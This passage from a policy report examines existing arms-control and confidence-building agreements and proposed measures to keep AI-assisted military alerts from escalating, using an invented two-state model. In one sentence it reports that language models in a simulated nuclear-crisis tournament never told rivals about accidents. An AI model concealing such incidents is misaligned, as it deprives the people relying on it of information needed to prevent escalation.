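A separate agreement, the *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (Nonproarchive, 1990), requires at least 14 days' notice of one major nuclear forces exercise involving heavy bombers each year. It has no end date, a party must give 12 months' notice to leave, and neither party has announced that it is leaving. In October 2022, eight months into the war in Ukraine, the Pentagon confirmed that Russia had given notice of its annual nuclear exercise. The notice helped American analysts recognise the activity as an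 exercise. Such notice would not help with a sudden alert, because a government that fears an attack tomorrow can't announce its response two weeks in advance.

### The Vienna Document

The Vienna Document comes closest to covering the troop movements and call-ups in a precaution spiral, because it deals with conventional forces. The members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include the United States and Russia, adopted the current version in 2011. It applies to military activity in Europe and Central Asia. The OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* describes it as politically binding, so no court can enforce it.

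A state must normally give 42 days' notice of a large exercise. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) puts the threshold for notice at 9,000 troops and the threshold for allowing foreign observers at 13,000. The first European agreement of this kind, in 1975, required 21 days' notice of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 troops. The later rules require states to disclose far more, but if an exercise is a surprise to the troops taking part, the government has to notify other states only when the exercise begins. On 26 February 2014, while Russian forces were seizing Crimea, Vladimir Putin ordered a surprise inspection of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia.

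Another part of the document suits sudden alerts much better. If forces make an unusual and unscheduled move outside their normal peacetime locations, a worried state can ask for an explanation, and the other state must reply within 48 hours. If the reply doesn't satisfy the worried state, it can call a meeting, which must take place within another 48 hours.

On 11 February 2022, Ukraine asked Russia to explain its military activity near the Ukrainian border and in occupied Crimea. Russia did not reply by the deadline and invaded on 24 February. Belarus, where Russian troops were exercising, answered its neighbours but said only that the exercise was too small to report. Estonian officials called the answer "insufficient".

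The procedure couldn't have reassured anyone in 2022, because Russia was about to attack. It might help more between two frightened states. Suppose a peaceful Orsa would give Tarn a convincing explanation 70% of the time, while an Orsa planning an attack would do so only 10% of the time. Tarn's estimate of the chance that Orsa was planning an attack, after allowing for the effect of its own alert, was 4.5%. A convincing explanation would lower it to about 0.7%, which is under the 1% threshold, and Tarn could bring its aircraft home. Without one, the estimate would rise to about 12%. These percentages are invented, and a convincing explanation would be much weaker evidence of peaceful intent if an aggressor had a good cover story.

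The document is still formally in force in late 2026, but Russia has largely stopped applying it since the invasion.

In 1991, four years after the Brasstacks crisis, India and Pakistan agreed to notify each other of major exercises and some troop movements near the border. The agreement's standing is now doubtful, because Pakistan said in April 2025, after an attack on tourists in Kashmir, that it might suspend all its agreements with India. The two armies fought the following month, but their telephone line stayed open, and the heads of military operations used it on 10 May to agree to stop firing.

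### Ships and aircraft at close range

The American and Soviet navies spent much of the 1960s harassing each other. The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement bars ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's vessels, and bars aircraft from making mock attacks on ships. Each side also gives three to five days' notice of anything on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft, and officers meet every year to review complaints. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Other changes in those years may have contributed to the decline, but the navies kept the agreement going even when relations were very bad, which suggests that both found it useful.

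The agreement remains in force between the United States and Russia, but a pilot can still ignore it. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit an American drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. The two defence chiefs spoke by telephone the next day.

Rules like these prevent some of the frightening reports that could start a precaution spiral. If Orsa's destroyers never aim their missile launchers at Tarn's ships, Tarn's software has one less action to misinterpret. But the agreement would still let Orsa send all its destroyers to sea without explaining why.

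The United States and China have looser arrangements. They have held regular talks on safety at sea under a 1998 agreement. In 2014 they signed two memoranda, one on notifying each other of major military activities and the other on how their ships should behave when they meet. In 2015 they added rules for encounters between aircraft and a procedure for using their defence telephone link in a crisis. The notices are voluntary and the rules aren't legally binding.

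China has broken off military contact with the United States when relations were worst. In August 2022 it cancelled several sets of military talks, including those on safety at sea, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. The talks resumed after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met that November. A government that sees contact as a favour to its rival is likely to withdraw it in a crisis. A warning aid in Washington would then process satellite images without an official explanation to check them against.

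### Shared warning data

In September 1998 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to share data on missile launches as their countries' warning systems detected them. In June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a memorandum to do this at a joint centre in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would work together. With some exceptions, each side would pass on its data almost immediately whenever it detected the launch of a ballistic missile or space rocket.

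The centre never opened. The governments argued about taxes and liability for accidents, and relations then deteriorated. A temporary version had already worked in Colorado around New Year 2000, when both countries worried that computers would mishandle the date and produce false warnings.

A permanent centre could have helped with an alarm like Petrov's, since American officers in the same room could have confirmed that no missiles were flying. It would be of little use to Tarn and Orsa, who already agree about which aircraft have moved.

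### Promises about AI

In a joint statement in November 2024, China and the United States promised to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes this wording alongside a broader promise by France and Britain, which covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear weapons. "Informing" could include assessing a missile warning. Neither promise has a deadline or a way to check compliance.

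The General Assembly quoted them in its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, adopted on 1 December 2025. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies to that effect, and calls for confidence-building measures. It also expresses concern about "shortened action and response windows", which is close to the problem of a fast spiral, though the concern is mainly about launch decisions.

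Such resolutions aren't legally binding, and the states this one is meant to restrain don't support it. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea voted against it, even though the text cited French and British policy. RSIS, a research school in Singapore, notes in *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) that every nuclear weapons state either opposed it or abstained.

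On the same day, the Assembly adopted a wider resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but voted against this one, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's objection that the resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". That objection is out of proportion to the resolution, whose main practical effect was to arrange three days of talks.

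The talks followed a report by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, that drew on submissions from 31 states. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the report listed miscalculation and unintended escalation among the dangers of military AI. Guterres encouraged states to consider confidence-building measures region by region. At the meeting in Geneva in June 2026, participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to simple exchanges of information. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the United States stayed away, Russia rejected any binding measure, and the participants agreed on little except that more talks would be useful.

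Governments have also made voluntary promises outside the UN. The United States launched a Political Declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. They promise to test their systems, train staff to guard against automation bias, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These promises cover decision aids as well as weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on responsible military AI the same year. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the text of the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

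Diplomats made little further progress in the autumn of 2026. In November, states negotiating over autonomous weapons agreed to hold more talks but made no firm commitment to limits, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The same month, a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, to pass a Russian resolution on governing AI. Its drafters had left out military uses, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. On 4 December, the 75 states that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons held a conference and called for human control over those weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to Lederer's *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (2026).

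### Would any of this have covered Tarn's aircraft?

Suppose Tarn and Orsa had accepted every one of these arrangements before Tarn's software recommended dispersing its fighters.

| Arrangement | Standing in late 2026 | Must Tarn explain the dispersal? |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | In force | No, but its leader could choose to |
| Accidents agreement | In force | No |
| Risk reduction centres | In operation | No, but it could volunteer a message |
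| Missile launch notices | In force | No |
| Strategic exercise notices | No withdrawal announced | No |
| Vienna Document, large exercises | In force, but Russia largely ignores it | No |
| Vienna Document, unusual activity | In force, but Russia largely ignores it | Yes, within 48 hours of a request |
| Incidents at Sea agreement | In force | No |
| US-China memoranda | In effect, not legally binding | No, notice is voluntary |
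| Joint warning centre | Never opened | No |
| US-China statement on nuclear use | Political promise | No |
| UN resolutions on military AI | Adopted, not legally binding | No |
| Political Declaration on military AI | Voluntary | No, but it must test the software and train the staff |

Only the Vienna Document's procedure for unusual activity would require an explanation. That duty depends on what the forces do and whether a neighbour is worried, so it hardly matters that the procedure was written for generals rather than software. Orsa wouldn't have to prove that AI had recommended the move.

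The 48-hour limit is a bigger problem. It might be short enough for a twelve-day spiral, but in a two-hour one, both air forces might be at full readiness before anyone in Tarn had drafted a reply.

The promises about AI would make almost no difference here, because Tarn's fighters were conventional and a commander approved the order.

Tarn might also be reluctant to admit that its software had noticed some fuel trucks at a coastal base and rated them as unusual. The truth would reassure Orsa, but it would also reveal which base Tarn was watching and what kind of activity sets off a warning.

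## Which new agreements would suit automated alert changes?

Researchers have proposed many agreements on military AI that governments haven't adopted. Most deal with autonomous weapons, drones that go astray or control of nuclear launch, and few would apply to two air forces that scatter their planes because they fear each other. Some measures against a precaution spiral therefore have to be inferred from the Tarn and Orsa model. No pair of rivals has tried any of these measures on AI warning aids, so the case for each rests on argument, older agreements and the model's invented figures.

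A useful agreement would change some part of the spiral, such as how a rival interprets an alert or how soon it responds. Each side would need to be able to check the other's compliance without learning its secrets. The agreement shouldn't help an attacker disguise its preparations, and it should still work in a crisis, when governments often cancel talks.

### Saying why forces have moved

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson discusses how the United States and China might prevent military crises that begin with AI. Other members of a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University reply in the same publication. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, suggests that the two countries notify each other of peacetime exercises involving drone swarms and other AI-enabled forces, and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggests advance notice of deployments. Both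 proposals cover planned activity. Based on the model, states could also send notices about sudden moves, explaining that an alert is a precaution or a response to the other side's alert.

When Tarn first scatters its fighters, it could tell Orsa that the move is only a precaution. This message alone would do little, because Orsa's estimate of 4.5% already allows for Tarn's false alarms and an attacker would send the same message. It would bring the estimate below Orsa's 1% threshold only if attackers sent it at most about a fifth as often as peaceful states do, and attackers have no reason to send it less often.

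A notice from Orsa that its dispersal is a response to Tarn's would help much more, because it would prevent double counting. If Tarn believed the notice, its estimate would stay near 4.5% instead of jumping to 68%. Tarn would then not call up reservists, because its threshold for doing so is 20%.

A real attacker could send this notice too. If Tarn reached this point 1,000 times, Orsa would be planning an attack about 45 times. Tarn would fail to call up its reservists on those 45 occasions, but would avoid a needless call-up on the other 955. Its aircraft would stay dispersed even after a false notice, because 4.5% is still above the 1% threshold. The trade-off gets worse if being able to hide an attack this easily encourages more attacks. If Orsa were initially five times as likely to be planning one, a believed notice would leave Tarn's estimate at about 19%, almost enough for a call-up.

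The notice should therefore include details that satellites can check. Orsa might write that it has moved 40 fighters because Tarn's left their base at 2 a.m., that no troops will board ships, and that its fighters will return within a day of Tarn's. If troops then boarded ships, the broken promise would be a warning. If an attacker were 50 times more likely than a peaceful Orsa to break it, Tarn's estimate of the chance that Orsa is planning an attack would rise from 4.5% to 70%.

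Orsa would reveal little by sending such a notice, since Tarn already assumes that Orsa's satellites can see its airfields. The practice might also survive a crisis, because Orsa could send the message without holding a meeting and would want Tarn to know that it wasn't attacking. But AI could forge a convincing message from a foreign government, so the two sides would need a way to authenticate the notices. Kahl proposes that both countries agree on how to check text and voice messages, and promise not to fake official communications.

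### A minimum delay

Participants in Wehsener and colleagues' nuclear exercise thought that AI in nuclear command should give leaders more time to check for false alarms and deception. This is the closest published idea to a minimum delay, but it would not require two rivals to wait. Suppose each state in the model waited six hours before carrying out any precaution its software recommended. Each round trip would take at least 12 hours, so 12 of them would take at least six days instead of two hours, which would give Tarn's officers time to ask about the fuel trucks.

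The expected loss from waiting rises with the likelihood of an attack. Suppose an attack, if one were coming, had a one-in-ten chance of arriving during the six hours. At Tarn's estimate of 4.3%, the expected loss from waiting is about 0.4*C*, less than half the loss from a needless alert. If a crisis had already pushed the estimate to 31%, the expected loss would be about 3*C*. Tarn would therefore be most tempted to break the agreement when events were moving fastest, which is also when it would most need the delay.

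Orsa couldn't easily check whether Tarn had waited, because it can see when the aircraft leave but not when the software recommended the move. Tarn could also claim that a general had proposed the move first. The two states could instead agree to announce each step six hours before taking it, and satellites could then confirm the timing. But an attacker would learn from the announcement how long Tarn's aircraft would remain parked in rows. No state would accept a six-hour delay after a missile warning, which may leave only 15 minutes to respond.

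Tarn could still adopt a delay on its own for reserve call-ups, where six hours matters little. It wouldn't need to tell Orsa.

### Steps that software may never start

*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Washington think tank CNAS, considers an agreement to keep nuclear launch decisions under strict human control and a ban on putting nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed submarines and aircraft. Kahl would go further and require a person to authorise any use of weapons when American and Chinese forces meet in peacetime. Sun and his Tsinghua colleague Xiao Qian both want agreed red lines. Sun's would forbid certain military uses of AI, while Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025), wants each country to mark out the sensitive areas where it won't cooperate.

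None of these lists covers conventional dispersals. Two rivals could add them, along with reserve call-ups and changes of alert level, which would mainly prevent a future system from moving forces without human approval. The addition would barely affect a precaution spiral in which an officer already signs every order. Sun warns that in many systems nominally under human control, people do little more than give formal approval.

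A rival would also struggle to check compliance. Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles that looked the same from the outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Inspectors have no such measurement for software. Researchers have methods that partly explain how a neural network produces its answers, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods cannot yet produce evidence that experts on all sides would accept.

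Kahl describes a "double-distinguishability problem". Inspectors would struggle to tell military AI software from civilian software, and to tell which drones or satellites contain AI at all. Showing them enough to settle either question could expose weaknesses or help spies.

Even a thorough inspection would cover only the program that inspectors saw that day, and Tarn could install another the next morning. Wehsener and colleagues mention zero-knowledge reviews, which use cryptography to prove a fact about a program without revealing the program. Such a proof might show that a particular version of Tarn's aid had no access to the system that sends orders, but not that Tarn's headquarters had no second aid or that the officer who approved the order had read it.

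Horowitz and Scharre think that cheating on a promise to keep people in control of nuclear launch would do other states little harm, because most states would sign only if this was already their practice. The same is probably true of a promise about dispersals. It would be easy to accept and hard to exploit, but a frightened rival would learn little from it.

### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

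Because a rival can see what a drone does but not its code, Horowitz and Scharre suggest an agreement on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near another country's forces, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement. They compare the problem to one European states faced with warships and privateers that spent long periods out of contact with their governments. Over several centuries, those states developed maritime prize law, which covered which ships the warships and privateers could attack, what markings they carried and how they had to treat a captured crew.

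The new agreement might require states to give notice before deployments in disputed areas and to set up a hotline for incidents. States could also promise that their autonomous vessels would never fire first. Ideally, breaking a rule would hurt the state that broke it. The rule against killing soldiers who surrender works this way, because an army that breaks it gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death.

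Other parts of the proposal are weaker. A state could mark a drone with paint, lights or a radio signal to show how autonomous it is, but the label could be false or confusing. Observers couldn't check it by looking at the drone, as they can when a fighter pilot tips a wing to show the missiles underneath. States could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, but the areas that most need such a rule are usually the ones they are arguing over. If Tarn withdrew its drones from the disputed islands, Orsa might claim that Tarn had given up the islands.

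Like the 1972 agreement, this one would prevent some alarming reports, but it wouldn't cover Tarn's piloted fighters moving between its own airfields. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* expects it to work best in peacetime. During the First World War, for example, submarine commanders stopped following the old prize rules because doing so meant surfacing and exposing their submarines to attack.

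### A channel for reporting AI errors

If a navigation failure sends a drone across a border, its owner may want to explain quickly. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) proposes using the Vienna Document's procedure for hazardous military incidents. Each state already has a contact point that can explain an incident and that other states can ask for clarification. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes procedures for notifying the other country of an AI incident and reviewing it afterwards. Wehsener and colleagues list hotlines and emergency teams for AI incidents, and the teams could talk to each other across borders.

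Persuading a rival that an error was real would be harder. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that it is difficult to show that software did something by accident. A related argument in Lawfare is that states can lie about their intentions more easily when a technology provides little evidence of them. An aggressor could send drones across the border to test Tarn's defences and blame a software fault each time. Sun wants crisis channels to include technical checks that could distinguish a failure from a hostile act. For instance, a state might hand over a damaged drone's flight record, but it would be reluctant to share a warning system's logs.

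Tarn could avoid that problem by describing only what its forces would do. For example, it could say that last night's dispersal was a mistake and that all aircraft would return by noon. Orsa could check by satellite that the aircraft had returned, without learning what had triggered the software.

States may also choose to keep quiet. In Payne's tournament of nuclear crises, the language models could have told their rivals about accidents, but none did. And a precaution spiral may contain no error to report. Sisson describes crises in which a technical failure or a government's decision causes damage that provokes a response. Tarn's fighters did no damage, so an officer looking for an incident to report would probably not think of them.

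The IAPS proposal uses the same format as the American and Chinese talks on safety at sea, which China has cancelled before. The new channel would therefore need people on duty even when diplomats stop meeting.

### Comparing tests

Under some proposals, rivals would share how they test military AI. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that states publish their testing procedures without revealing details of particular systems. Similarly, the United States already encourages other countries to conduct legal reviews of new weapons but keeps its own individual reviews private. Kahl wants China and the United States to exchange testing principles and "processes (not code)", including for surveillance and command systems. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) argues that Washington should share such methods widely because military AI accidents are in nobody's interest.

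Horowitz and Scharre also point out that better testing gives a rival better weapons. Orsa may find this worth accepting for a warning aid, since it gains little from false alarms in Tarn's software. If testing cut Tarn's false alarms from 2% of peaceful weeks to 1%, spirals would start half as often. But Orsa, knowing this, would have more reason to worry when Tarn did scatter its aircraft, and its estimate would be 8.7% instead of 4.5%.

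The published proposals leave out the most useful test, which would run each side's aid against a simulated rival that reacts to alerts. Tarn and Orsa could agree on the test's design and run it separately, but neither could be sure that the other had tested the aid it actually used.

### Practising together

A joint exercise could help Tarn estimate how often a peaceful Orsa answers an alert with one of its own, which is the number Tarn most needs. Sun proposes joint crisis simulations to reduce suspicion. Tarn and Orsa could hold one with two invented countries and a simple warning aid that both sides had examined, so that neither revealed its own. If Tarn had assumed that a peaceful Orsa would answer one alert in ten, Orsa's dispersal would raise Tarn's estimate to 30%. If Orsan officers answered half of the alerts in the exercise and Tarn adopted that figure, the estimate would rise only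 to 7.9%, and Tarn would no longer call up its reservists.

An aggressor might act nervous during the exercise so that Tarn would later dismiss its real preparations. It might also learn how much activity Tarn tolerates. Officers playing a game may not behave as they would in a real crisis. But the exercise would at least teach each staff that the other side reacts to alerts, and they would remember this even if their governments later stopped talking.

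Some evidence suggests that governments would accept this kind of contact. In a UN study, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas (2024) asked delegates from a range of countries to score possible measures from 1 to 4. Regular military talks about situations that could escalate scored 3.4 for acceptability and 3.5 for likely impact. A new international forum on AI safety scored only 2.8 for acceptability. Puscas cautions that a larger group might have answered differently. None of the measures specifically concerned alert levels.

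### Standing down together

Once both states are on full alert, neither wants to relax first. In the more dangerous version of the game of alerts, each has to be at least 89% sure that the other will stand down before it does so itself. Austria and Russia in 1913, and India and Pakistan in 1987, escaped a similar position by agreeing to reduce their forces, but they had to work out the terms during the crisis. Tarn and Orsa could write and rehearse a procedure for standing down together in advance. No published proposal describes one for AI-assisted alerts, so the outline here is an inference from the game and those two cases.

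Each side would begin by withdrawing the forces most useful for an attack. Orsa might send troops away from its landing ships while Tarn moved its bombers inland, and both would keep their air defences ready. Once satellites confirmed those moves, each would bring home a fifth of its fighters, wait a day, and continue. A surprise attack during the first stage couldn't destroy a whole air force on the ground. If that brought the worst payoff back from −6 to 0, the confidence each side needed would fall from 89% to 67%.

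Each warning aid would need a copy of the schedule. Its software might mistake the heavy activity of returning aircraft for a new deployment, or a sudden quiet for the lull before an attack. With the schedule, the software could check whether the quiet began when expected.

An aggressor could follow the plan until enough of Tarn's aircraft were back in their rows, and then attack. Small stages limit the damage but don't remove the risk, since aircraft can take off again within minutes. But both sides could check compliance with most of the plan by satellite, without seeing any software, and either could stop at the current stage if the other fell behind.

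### Would rivals accept any of this?

Revealing how a warning system works would help an attacker avoid detection, and slowing the system would give the attacker a head start. Miotto expects states to hide the flaws in their military AI, because admitting them would make their forces look weak. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that a country unsure whether its nuclear forces would survive a first strike may refuse to limit automation, because it may see automatic retaliation as protection. Talks are also hardest to arrange between the rivals who need them most. In *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, Romansky (2025) describes global negotiations as deadlocked, partly because governments believe they must trade security against legal and ethical concerns. Xiao thinks China and the United States can make progress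 only if they first rebuild basic trust.

Miotto proposes leaving the software alone and concentrating on equipment and deployments that others can see. If Orsa put AI-guided drones along the border, Tarn would care more about why they were there than how well their software worked. Some cooperation has also been possible in cyber security, a similar field, even though states guard their cyber capabilities closely. Between 2013 and 2016 the OSCE adopted 16 voluntary measures on cyber security, including exchanges of doctrine.

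Agreements can also keep working after relations worsen. When Chinese and Indian soldiers fought in the Himalayas in 2020, they mostly avoided using firearms, as earlier agreements required. Horowitz and Scharre think this probably saved lives, even though the agreements did not prevent the fighting. CNAS (2026) makes a modest case for new talks between Washington and Beijing, which at best could stop AI from causing crises and help leaders halt a spiral.

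The sceptics are right to doubt a minimum delay and limits on software, because a state would have to give up time or secrets without knowing whether its rival had done the same. Their objections to a response notice or a staged stand-down are weaker, since both mainly concern aircraft and ships that the rival is already watching. Orsa could start sending response notices without an agreement, and Tarn would be free to ignore them.

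### Which measures look most useful?

This ranking is a judgement about precaution spirals only. An incidents agreement, for example, would rank higher for preventing collisions between drones.

| Rank | Measure | What it changes | Can the rival check it without learning secrets? | Could an attacker exploit it? | Would it survive a crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notice that an alert is a response | How the rival assesses the alert | Partly, by satellite | Yes, as cover | Probably |
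| 2 | Rehearsed stand-down | How alerts come down | Mostly, by satellite | Yes, but in small stages | Possibly |
| 3 | Joint exercises | What each side expects of the other | Little to check | Yes, by acting nervous | The lessons would |
| 4 | Channel for AI errors | How the rival assesses accidents | Partly | Yes, as an excuse | Uncertain |
| 5 | Autonomous incidents agreement | How many alarming reports arise | Yes, by watching behaviour | A little | Less likely than in peacetime |
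| 6 | Exchange of testing practices | How often false alarms occur | Only in part | A little | The talks might stop |
| 7 | Minimum delay | How fast alerts grow | No | Yes, as a head start | Unlikely |
| 8 | List of steps software may never start | Who begins a step | No | Hardly | Nobody could tell |

A notice that only called an alert precautionary would rank much lower than one that identified it as a response. Governments would probably do best to start with joint exercises, even though these rank third. Orsa's notice keeps Tarn's estimate near 4.5% only if Tarn already believes that a peaceful Orsa would have reacted, and Tarn is more likely to believe this if its officers have seen it happen during exercises.
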